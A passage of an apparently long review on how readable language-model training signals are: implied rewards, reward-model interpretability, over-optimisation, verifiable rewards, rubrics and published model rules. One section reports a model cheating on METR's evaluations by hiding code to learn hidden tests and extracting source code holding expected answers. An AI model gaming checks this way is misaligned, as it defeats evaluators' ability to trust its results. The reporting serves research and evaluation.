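| Chat | Held-out chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics set | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

After training on chat, implied rewards did clearly better than explicit reward models on mathematics and code, and the paper leaves the reason open. Further tests counted against some other explanations for why implied rewards do worse elsewhere. Dropping the reference model from the formula didn't close the gap, and neither did giving explicit reward models the representations of every intermediate token.

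These accuracies measure agreement with the preference labels, so a low one doesn't mean the closed-form result is wrong. In the paraphrase test, the log ratio correctly shows that tuning made the reworded agreement less likely relative to the reworded disagreement. But someone who had only the implied reward, and used those paraphrases to infer what the training had favoured, would conclude that it had favoured disagreement.

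## Evidence from reading reward models and preference data

Explicit reward models were more accurate than implicit rewards on reworded answers, so they may be a better place to look for what training favoured. Nobody can read this from a released reward model's weights, so researchers have examined the model's scores, its internal features, and the human choices it was trained on.

### Scoring every one-word answer

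Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, asked reward models "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer and ranked them. Gemma models have about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 models about 128,000, including fragments of code, emoji and pieces of words in many languages. This method, exhaustive token search, involves no sampling, so it is certain to find each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. It is impractical for answers much longer than one token, because each extra token multiplies the number of possible answers by the vocabulary size.

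The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all of which ranked well on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Two came from the same developer, one built from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", "felicity", "wonder" and "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama model ranked "freedom" first and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The two models differed even more in their lowest scores, which the Gemma model gave mostly to violent words and slurs and the Llama model mostly to fragments of code.

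Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In a search over slightly longer answers, the word "Jews" appeared in the Gemma model's lowest-scoring answers to both "the greatest thing ever" and "the worst thing ever". We'd want a low score for the second question, but low scores for both suggest that the model penalises any mention of the group. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear disproportionately often in the rejected responses in the training data.

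To compare the models with people, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a reward model and the human ranking was 0.29, meaning that the two ordered about 64% of pairs the same way. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 77% of pairs. People ranked "Universe" first, while its average rank among the models was about 320. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, but one chose "Sports bra" and another the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Some disagreement between the models and the website's users was likely, because the users aren't a representative sample and they saw pictures. The disagreement among the models is harder to explain, because they all did well on the same leaderboard.

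Many tokens scored badly on both the "best" and "worst" questions, and a few, such as "depends" and "impossible", scored well on both, so the "worst" ranking was not simply the "best" ranking reversed. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, although preference training gives no obvious reason why they should. Once the analysis controlled for how positive each word was, this effect remained significant in only two of the ten models on the "best" question, but in eight on the "worst" question. Christian and colleagues suggest that the influence of word frequency carries over from pretraining.

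### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. The 2025 study found weak evidence that the choice of this base model matters. On its own, the base model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how similar the reward models' rankings were, but it added little explanatory power once the analysis included leaderboard position.

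In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on the same ten models, four built from Gemma 2 and six from Llama 3. They wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst, by varying the adjective, the superlative and the request for a short answer. They then looked at how each model ranked words from the "Big Two" dictionary, which psychologists compiled to measure concern with agency and communion. Agency words are about individual goals (success, ability, freedom), and communion words are about relationships (love, family, friendship). The main text gives the number of ranked words as 263, while an appendix describes a list of 162 nouns.

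For the positive questions, the Llama models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and communion words lower. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. We'd expect this if the models differ in what they score as good, and not merely in which words they score highly regardless of the question. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. With bell-shaped distributions, a random draw from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap heavily.

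The difference between the Gemma and Llama models is also one of degree, because both had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. The Gemma models ranked words about care higher for the positive questions and lower for the negative ones. But they ranked words about authority, loyalty and sanctity higher for both kinds of question, which looks more like a preference for certain words than a moral view.

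A comparison of the ten released reward models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because three of the four Gemma models had 27 billion parameters and none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves. They compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns in both vocabularies. The agency and communion pattern appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the pretrained versions, even though the pretrained versions had no preference training.

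They then compared the two families across the whole shared vocabulary, using the implied-reward formula as if Llama were a tuned version of Gemma. The plain log ratio works badly for this. A junk token whose probability is one in a trillion under one model and one in a billion under the other gets a log ratio of 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers' solution was the mixture-weighted log ratio, which multiplies the log ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

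$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second. The junk token's score falls to about 0.000000003. A token whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 has a log ratio of only 1.39 but a weighted score of 0.35.

To validate the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer the positive questions with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and checked which of eight candidate measures ranked those ten words at the top. Four did, but the plain log ratio did not. When the test prompts lacked the chat formatting used in training, two measures tied for best. They chose the mixture-weighted one because swapping the two models only flips its sign.

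Of the 85,517 tokens that Llama and Gemma share, "Freedom" most distinguished Llama from Gemma on the "greatest thing ever" question, with a score of 0.50. "Love" came second to last at −0.39, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size. The top of the list also contains "That" and word fragments like "Un" and "Cur", so the score reflects differences in phrasing as well as anything we might call a value. The score is an implied reward, but it was never a training target, because neither model was tuned from the other.

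The retraining experiments are the strongest evidence that the reward models inherit this difference. Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. On about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then persisted. With subsets of another dataset, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons rose from 13,000 to 106,000, and about 100,000 seemed necessary to mitigate it. The amount of data affected the gap much more than its source did.

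That figure may not carry over to other models. The team's reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma ones, and their gap with Llama persisted at the largest amount of data. A large gap also remained between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the base model's abilities. The team trained its own models with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training all the weights might remove more of what the reward models inherit from their base models.

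Publishing every comparison therefore isn't quite enough to make the training signal transparent. The published choices leave some scores undetermined, and those scores depend on the base model, so two developers could fit reward models to the same choices and end up rewarding different things.

### Splitting a score into named features

A reward model's scores show which answers it favours but not why. Researchers can look for reasons with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They train it to reconstruct the original activations from those few features, then try to name each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

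Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built this step into the reward model. Their design, SARM, cuts a Llama 3 model off halfway up, passes the activations at the response's last token through a sparse autoencoder, and computes the reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $w_i$ is a weight learnt from ordinary preference comparisons. In the version built from a 3-billion-parameter model, at most 144 of about 49,000 features can be active, so every score is a sum of at most 144 terms. This breaks the reward down exactly by feature, but not by token, because all the features come from the last token.

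Making the reward model readable sacrificed little accuracy. The largest SARM, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for a conventional 7.5-billion-parameter model trained on similar data. Replacing the trained encoder with a randomly initialised one lowered SARM's score to 68.4.

The features' names are less reliable than the sums. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote each name after seeing examples of text that activated the feature. Some names seem apt, such as "harmful actions and advice" for a feature with a negative weight. But the examples for "ethical considerations" include a stock closing line inviting further questions, and those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about sausages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the features are not guaranteed to match human concepts.

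To test one feature by intervention, they picked the feature most associated with safe answers in one dataset, multiplied its weight by a constant, and rescored the responses in another. Scores for good answers to safety questions rose clearly, and other scores barely changed. Since the reward is a weighted sum, changing a feature's weight changes the scores of exactly those responses where the feature is active. The experiment therefore shows that this feature is active mainly on safe answers, including in new data. It doesn't test whether the names given to the thousands of other features are accurate.

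In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to ordinary reward models after training. They had trained the reward models from small Llama models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They looked for features that were much more active in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. GPT-4o then rated how relevant the top features were to safety, and they kept the 32 that got the highest rating. On a random sample of 500 features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time.

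Most of the testing was indirect. The researchers used the 32 features to find the comparisons that taught safety most strongly, reversed their labels, and trained new reward models on the altered data. The table gives RewardBench scores for the 1-billion-parameter model after reversing 5% of the labels.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| No labels reversed | 92.3 | 89.4 |
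| At random | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| By GPT-4o-mini's ratings | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| By the reward model's own score gap | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| By the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Only the features identified pairs that mattered for safety but not for general chat. Removing the 4% of pairs that the features ranked lowest had a smaller effect in the other direction, raising the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2. These results are good evidence that the features carry information about the data, but they don't show that the original reward model used them to compute its scores.

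The paper's evidence for that comes from one small experiment. Multiplying one feature's activity by five raised the average score of chosen responses by 1.04 in 20 safety comparisons and by 0.02 in 20 chat comparisons. The other 31 features have only names and ratings, and at least one name looks wrong. The paper calls feature 11702 "harmful or unsafe content", but the accompanying explanations describe text about avoiding harm. The feature is more active in rejected responses, one of which refuses to give tips on a move in the video game *Dark Souls*, so it could represent needless refusals.

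Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, give a more general reason to distrust the names given to features. They studied answers that a model had produced during reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, not a preference reward model. Using 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and kept the features that best distinguished the two groups. Those features separated the groups well, with a silhouette score of 0.79 (1 is perfect separation and 0 is none). This separation alone doesn't show that the features represent good reasoning.

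But a simple classifier that only counted words and phrases could also tell the groups apart. Given an unseen pair of answers, one high-reward and one low-reward, it would rank them correctly about 75% of the time. A classifier that knew only the answer's length, whether the reasoning section had been closed, and whether there was a boxed final answer scored about 70%, with a wide margin of error. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. The features mostly detected whether the model had finished. The silhouette score on all 16,384 features was only 0.005, and an existing autoencoder trained on ordinary text didn't separate the groups at all.

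The study is small, with single runs and a briefly trained autoencoder, but its controls are easy to apply and would also suit the reward-model work. Refusals tend to use a few stock phrases, so a word counter might find many of the same safety comparisons as the 32 features. Shi and colleagues compared their method with random choice, reward gaps and a language model's ratings, but not with a word counter.

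### Describing preference data in words

Another approach skips the reward model and summarises the judges' choices. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024) have a language model propose principles that would explain each choice between two responses, such as "prefer the more concise answer". An algorithm groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, and checks how often each principle picks the response that the judge picked. The best few principles form a "constitution". They then test whether a language model that reads the constitution can predict the judges' choices.

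A language model can predict many human choices without any constitution, because it already shares common preferences. To control for this, Findeis and colleagues also reversed the labels in a set of human comparisons. On the reversed data, GPT-4o did worse than chance without a constitution and better than chance with one, so the constitution must have carried information. On the original labels, where the model's defaults already agreed with people, the constitution added little. A constitution that predicts judgments well may still not describe the judges' actual reasons. If longer answers in a dataset also tend to be more thorough, principles about length and thoroughness will predict about equally well.

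*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli et al., 2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to the difference between the text embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) of the two responses in each preference pair. A language model names the resulting features, and a regression estimates how each one affects a response's chance of being preferred. Across seven datasets, a small number of named features accounted for most of the predictive signal that a black-box model could extract. That signal is modest, since reward models often mispredict held-out choices.

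The summaries were still informative. Reddit users preferred jokes and informality, which the judges in two other datasets disliked. Users of LMArena, a website where people choose between chatbots' answers, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples and retrained, safety improved by 37% with no loss in general performance. A developer could publish a summary like this alongside the data, and outsiders could check the summary's predictions on comparisons they had collected themselves.

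### What optimisation does to a readable score

Even if we could read a reward model perfectly, we wouldn't know what a model tuned on it had learnt, partly because the outcome also depends on the reference model. The Gemma reward model in the 2025 study scored "Love" and "sonder" almost equally, at 4.28 and 4.22, but a model tuned on it would still write "Love" far more often if the reference model did. Christian and colleagues say it's unclear how the patterns they found interact with the base model and the KL penalty during tuning.

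Training also searches far more of the possible responses than any reader does. The same reward model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, the highest for any single token. When the researchers used an optimiser to search slightly longer answers, they found that the same word between double asterisks, which mark bold type, scored 9.0. A reader would be unlikely to guess this from the list of one-word answers, yet under the Bradley–Terry formula the gap means that a judge would prefer the bold version 99% of the time.

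Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, now the standard early study of over-optimisation. Collecting human judgements at every step was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised responses against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell.

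Simple curves fitted the gold score well. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, and for reinforcement learning, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a' - b'\log d)$$

where the constants depend on the proxy. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2 (invented numbers), the best-of-$n$ gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt, and is back to zero when $d$ is 5. Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more comparisons, did better. In the reinforcement learning experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the gold score attainable at a given divergence, so it worked much like stopping early.

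Later work found ways to reduce overoptimization, but the problem persisted. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several proxy reward models and either penalised responses on which they disagreed or used the lowest score. This nearly eliminated the decline in quality for best-of-$n$ sampling, even with a quarter of the labels wrong, and reduced it for reinforcement learning. In 2024, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found similar curves for DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. Quality often began to fall before the first pass through the data was complete.

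All of these curves require a gold score for comparison. In real training, the gold standard is human judgement, so even someone who understands the proxy well needs new human judgements of the tuned model's outputs to detect the decline.

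## Training signals that people can read: likelihoods, program checks, rubrics and published rules

A developer who wants a transparent training signal could build it from things people can already read, such as log loss on labelled text, a program, a checklist or a published document, rather than trying to interpret a reward model. Labelled text, programs and checklists each have some, but not all, of the four properties of log loss (a complete formula, a measurement that outsiders can repeat, a known optimum and a score for every token). A published document has none of them on its own, but it states the developer's intentions most directly.

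### Conditional training

The design closest to pretraining keeps log loss and changes only the text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of bringing human preferences into pretraining, three of which alter the loss. Conditional training, which leaves the loss unchanged, got the best overall results. In this method, an automatic scorer rates each sentence of the training text, or each line of code. The developer puts a "good" marker before those whose scores reach a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trains the model to predict the marked text in the usual way. To use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

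The formula and the score for every token are the same as in pretraining, and anyone who has the scorer and the threshold can reproduce the markers. The optimum is also easy to describe, because after a "good" marker the ideal predictor follows the distribution of the sentences that passed. If 95% of sentences pass in some context, each of them becomes about 1.05 times as likely as in ordinary text, and the rest become impossible. The implied reward therefore has only two levels, so a sentence that barely passes gains as much as an excellent one.

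Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens, with three separate aims: avoiding toxic language, not revealing personal information, and writing Python code that follows a standard style guide. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Adding the markers later in training worked less well. The score for personal information was 0.0013 with markers throughout training, 0.0018 with markers only in the second half, and 0.0023 with markers only in the last tenth.

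The scorer is the weak point. The style scorer was a program that applied published rules, but the toxicity scorer was a neural network as large as the language model it helped train. The researchers also evaluated the results with the same scorers, so the low scores show that the models learnt what the scorers measure, which may differ from what people would prefer. Over-optimisation should be less of a worry than in reinforcement learning, because the model is trained only to imitate existing text, not to find new text that scores too highly. The method also made the output less varied and the code models worse at a programming test. An automated search for hostile prompts was still finding more damaging ones after ten rounds.

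In a related method, *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning token through unsafe passages and then steers the model away from continuations where that token is likely. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes control tokens as early work and goes much further by adding a judge and an online form of DPO to continued pretraining. If this approach becomes common, pretraining will lose some of the transparency that makes it a standard of comparison.

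### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-$n$ sampling, familiar from the over-optimisation experiments, leaves the weights alone and returns whichever of the reference model's $n$ responses a scorer rates highest. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact output distribution. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single response from the reference model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ responses do, which happens with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtracting the cases where all of them score lower than $y$ gives

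$$\pi^{(n)}(y\mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

provided that no two responses have the same score. With four samples, the three-response example used earlier comes out as follows.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Best-of-4 probability | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.063 | −2.079 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.347 | 0.146 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.590 | 1.082 |

The probabilities depend only on the order of the rewards, so they would be the same if C's reward were 200. The log ratios therefore no longer reveal the gaps between rewards. Both gaps are 1 here, but calculating them from the log ratios would give 2.23 and 0.94.

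For long responses, each of which is very unlikely, the formula is roughly $nF(y)^{n-1}$ times the reference probability. With four samples, a response at the 90th percentile of scores becomes 2.9 times as likely, a median response becomes half as likely, and no response becomes more than four times as likely. An outsider who has the reference model and the scorer can estimate a response's percentile by sampling a few hundred other responses and counting how many score lower.

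Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, regard this indifference to scale as natural. They argue that if judges only compare responses, it isn't clear that responses have true numerical rewards rather than just an order. They prove that best-of-$n$ with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal for win rate, the share of comparisons that its responses win, as long as the scorer mostly agrees with the true order on typical responses. When $n$ is too large, it still picks responses that the scorer overrates. To fix this, they propose penalising candidates that are unlikely under the reference model.

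Beirami and colleagues also show that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is only an upper bound on the KL divergence from the reference model. Many papers, including the over-optimisation study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, had used it as the divergence itself. In the table above, the true value is 0.56 and the formula gives 0.64. The error can be much larger if there are only two possible responses and they are equally likely, because the divergence can then never exceed 0.69, while the formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples. The formula is nearly exact when every response has a probability far below $1/n^2$, which is more realistic for long answers.

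*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) makes the selection partly random, so the output distribution approaches the KL-penalised optimum as $n$ grows. The log ratios would then be informative about reward gaps again.

Best-of-$n$ takes $n$ times as much computation per answer, and the scorer usually rates whole responses rather than individual tokens. The scorer is also usually a reward model, which is itself hard to interpret. But best-of-$n$ leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it doesn't give the model new tendencies that need explaining. This advantage disappears if the developer then fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, as Meta did with Llama 2.

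### Rewards computed by programs

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program replaces the reward model. For a mathematics problem, it compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming task, it runs a set of tests. The reward is therefore a short piece of code that people can read, and anyone with the code, the problems and the model can measure how often the model succeeds. Like most reward models, the program gives one score for the whole response rather than one per token.

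With a KL penalty, the optimum has a known closed form, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the relative probabilities of the correct answers unchanged. If the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.5, the optimal tuned model solves it 45% of the time. But Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, note that several large training efforts have dropped the penalty. Without it, every model that always answers correctly scores equally well on the objective, whether its reasoning is sound, unreadable or unrelated to the answer. The training algorithm and the starting model determine which of these models emerges. We also can't read the reward from the log ratio, because the formula for the implied reward requires $\beta$ to be above zero.

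Researchers also disagree about how much the reward matters. Some think that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the base model's distribution, making likely responses likelier without teaching anything new. One form of sharpening raises every response's probability to a power and rescales. Squaring 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. If this kind of sharpening explained everything, we could describe the tuned model with the base model and that power, and we would learn little from reading the reward program. Mittal and colleagues cite claims from earlier work that models can improve even when the reward is spurious.

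Their own experiments compared the two explanations using the same reinforcement learning procedure. In one condition, the reward was 1 for a correct answer. In another, it was the response's log-probability under the base model, which is pure sharpening. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter model, on the Math-500 test.

| Reward during training | Accuracy with early stopping (%) | Accuracy at the end (%) |
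|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.8 | 66.9 |
| Log-probability under the base model | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| The same, with responses of fixed length | 63.1 | 60.0 |

Sharpening helped at first, but then accuracy collapsed while the training reward kept rising, so the optimiser wasn't at fault. The highest-scoring response under this objective tends to be very short, because log-probabilities have the same bias towards short answers that Li and colleagues had to correct in their recovered rewards. When Mittal and colleagues removed the incentive to stop early, most of the collapse disappeared.

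On harder competition problems, with a 4-billion-parameter model, the correct-answer reward consistently worked better than sharpening. Two methods that sharpen only during generation, with no training, did worse than ordinary sampling. These results cover only small models and mathematics, but there the content of the reward clearly mattered, so it is worth reading what a reward measures. The experiment also shows that a transparent objective can produce a poor model. Log-probability under an open model has a complete formula, a known optimum and a score for every token, yet training towards it produced a model that failed four out of five problems.

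### When a check and its purpose differ

People can read a program check and still not notice everything it would accept or wrongly reject. Two recent cases show how much they can miss. Both involve evaluations rather than training, but verifiable rewards use the same kinds of checks.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a fault and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Three software experts reviewed each problem before OpenAI released the set in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each of these problems, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the 138.

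In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and required features that the description didn't ask for. The tests for one problem covered three faults, although its description covered only one. The audit looked only at problems that o3 often failed, where flawed tests are most likely, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the full set. Even if all the other problems were sound, about 16% of the full set would be flawed. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

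A model trained on such tests would get no reward for many correct solutions, and might be rewarded for guessing or remembering an arbitrary name. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't, and which came from the project's later release notes.

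A check can also accept work that it should reject. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts.

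| How cheating attempts count | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its outputs are the same in every row. To choose a row, someone has to decide what the task's designers meant, and the test program doesn't contain that information. The instructions matter too, since METR believes that their exact wording can affect how often a model cheats. (OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.)

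If a program accepted such attempts during training, reinforcement learning would make them more frequent. We could still say exactly what the training rewarded, which is passing the program's checks, but that description would be a poor guide to what the developer wanted.

### Rubrics and the model that grades them

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, replace the program with a checklist written for each prompt. A language model decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

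$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight. A verifiable reward is the special case with only one criterion, which a program can check.

One of their examples asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe answer is about 150, because correcting the acidosis too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has seven criteria. Two are essential (using the formula and recommending about 150), three are important (explaining the partial dose, showing the calculation and using the patient's data), one is optional, and one concerns a pitfall. In the experiments, essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9, so the weights in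 this rubric add up to 5.3.

Suppose a response applies the formula to the patient's data correctly and then recommends all 780 at once. It meets one essential and one important criterion, for a reward of 0.32. The grader must decide whether it also earns credit for showing the calculation, which would raise the reward to 0.45, because that criterion also mentions noting the adjusted dose. A dangerous answer gets about a third of the maximum reward or more, and anyone who reads the rubric can see why and change the weights.

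A reader might also notice that the pitfall is worded the wrong way round. According to the paper, pitfalls are phrased positively, so that meeting them earns credit, but this one describes the mistake of failing to mention the risks of a full dose. A grader that took the wording literally would add 0.9 for the omission. An error like this would be much harder to find in the weights of a reward model.

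The medical dataset has about 20,000 prompts and 155,000 criteria, and GPT-4o generated nearly all of the criteria from reference answers. People can inspect any part of this training signal, but they would need sampling or another model to inspect the whole.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried having the grader read the rubric and give the response one overall score from 1 to 10. This design did best overall, ahead of the weighted sum, and beat a grader without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by physicians. They describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. With the overall score, nobody can calculate how much each criterion contributed, because the rubric is only an input to the grader. In a later comparison, removing the importance labels from the rubrics changed the result only slightly, from 37.2% to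 38.8%, so the published weights may not have influenced the grader much.

Even with the weighted sum, a neural network produces each $c_j$. The rubric's criteria are clearly named, but the grader may not apply them as written, whereas SARM, the reward model built on a sparse autoencoder, has features with exact values but uncertain names. Outsiders can reproduce the reward only with the same grader, GPT-4o-mini, which is proprietary. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench results, so some of the improvement may reflect its biases. This concern applies less to the tuned models' gains of up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

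Rubrics have spread since then. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses program checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and reports that the combination does better than either alone. Other work adds criteria that penalise spurious steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check on the final answer would miss. Rubrics recover some of the detail that a single score lacks, but they still score each criterion rather than each token, and the grader has to make another judgement for every criterion added.

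### Published rules

Program checks and rubrics apply to particular tasks. Some developers also publish general rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents describe in prose how the company wants its models to behave and which considerations should take priority when they conflict. Unlike a reward program, they state the developer's intentions directly, and they let users tell whether a surprising answer is a failure or a deliberate policy.

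Published rules have none of the four properties as training signals. A developer has to turn the prose into demonstrations, comparisons, rubrics or instructions for a grader before it can change a model's weights, and two developers could do this very differently with the same document. A rule that safety outweighs helpfulness doesn't specify how large a benefit would justify a small risk, but the training data and reward models will imply an answer. To reproduce the signal, an outsider would need those data and reward models, and would need to know how much importance the developer gave to each aim, which the document alone doesn't supply.

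Researchers can still test how fully such a document determines what a model should do. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between values, and collected responses from twelve leading models. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, they violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The researchers trace the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and rules too coarse to distinguish better responses from worse ones. They also found that model families consistently prioritised different values, and suggest that models can develop different characters even when their training objectives are similar.

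The ratio of 5 to 13 doesn't measure how common violations are in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to create conflicts. The twelve models came from several families, so some of their disagreement may reflect different rules rather than gaps in one set of rules. A difficult scenario might also cause both disagreement and mistakes even if the rules were clear. The method is more useful for finding passages to rewrite than for measuring how closely a model follows its specification.

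A more direct test would examine the document without the models. A developer could publish its own verdicts on a set of difficult scenarios, and outsiders could measure how often people who had read only the rules reached the same verdicts. Low agreement would show that the developer's decisions depended on something it hadn't written down.

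## Experiments that recover a known reward from behaviour

When a developer releases no readable training signal, outsiders have to infer one from what the tuned model writes. In theory they can, up to some ambiguity, if training reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. To test whether this works in practice, researchers tune a model on a reward they have chosen. They then infer a reward using only the differences between responses sampled from the tuned model and the reference model, and compare it with the one they chose.

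Researchers can compare the scores that the known and inferred rewards give the same texts. They can also retrain the reference model on the inferred reward and check whether it behaves like the original tuned model. Retraining is the harder test, because it can push the model towards text where nobody has compared the two rewards.

Three studies have done this with language models. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) looked for a single reward that separates the two models' responses. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) inferred a probability distribution over possible rewards. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate network to recognise the tuned model's responses.

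| | Hidden reward | Tuned models | Form of the inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
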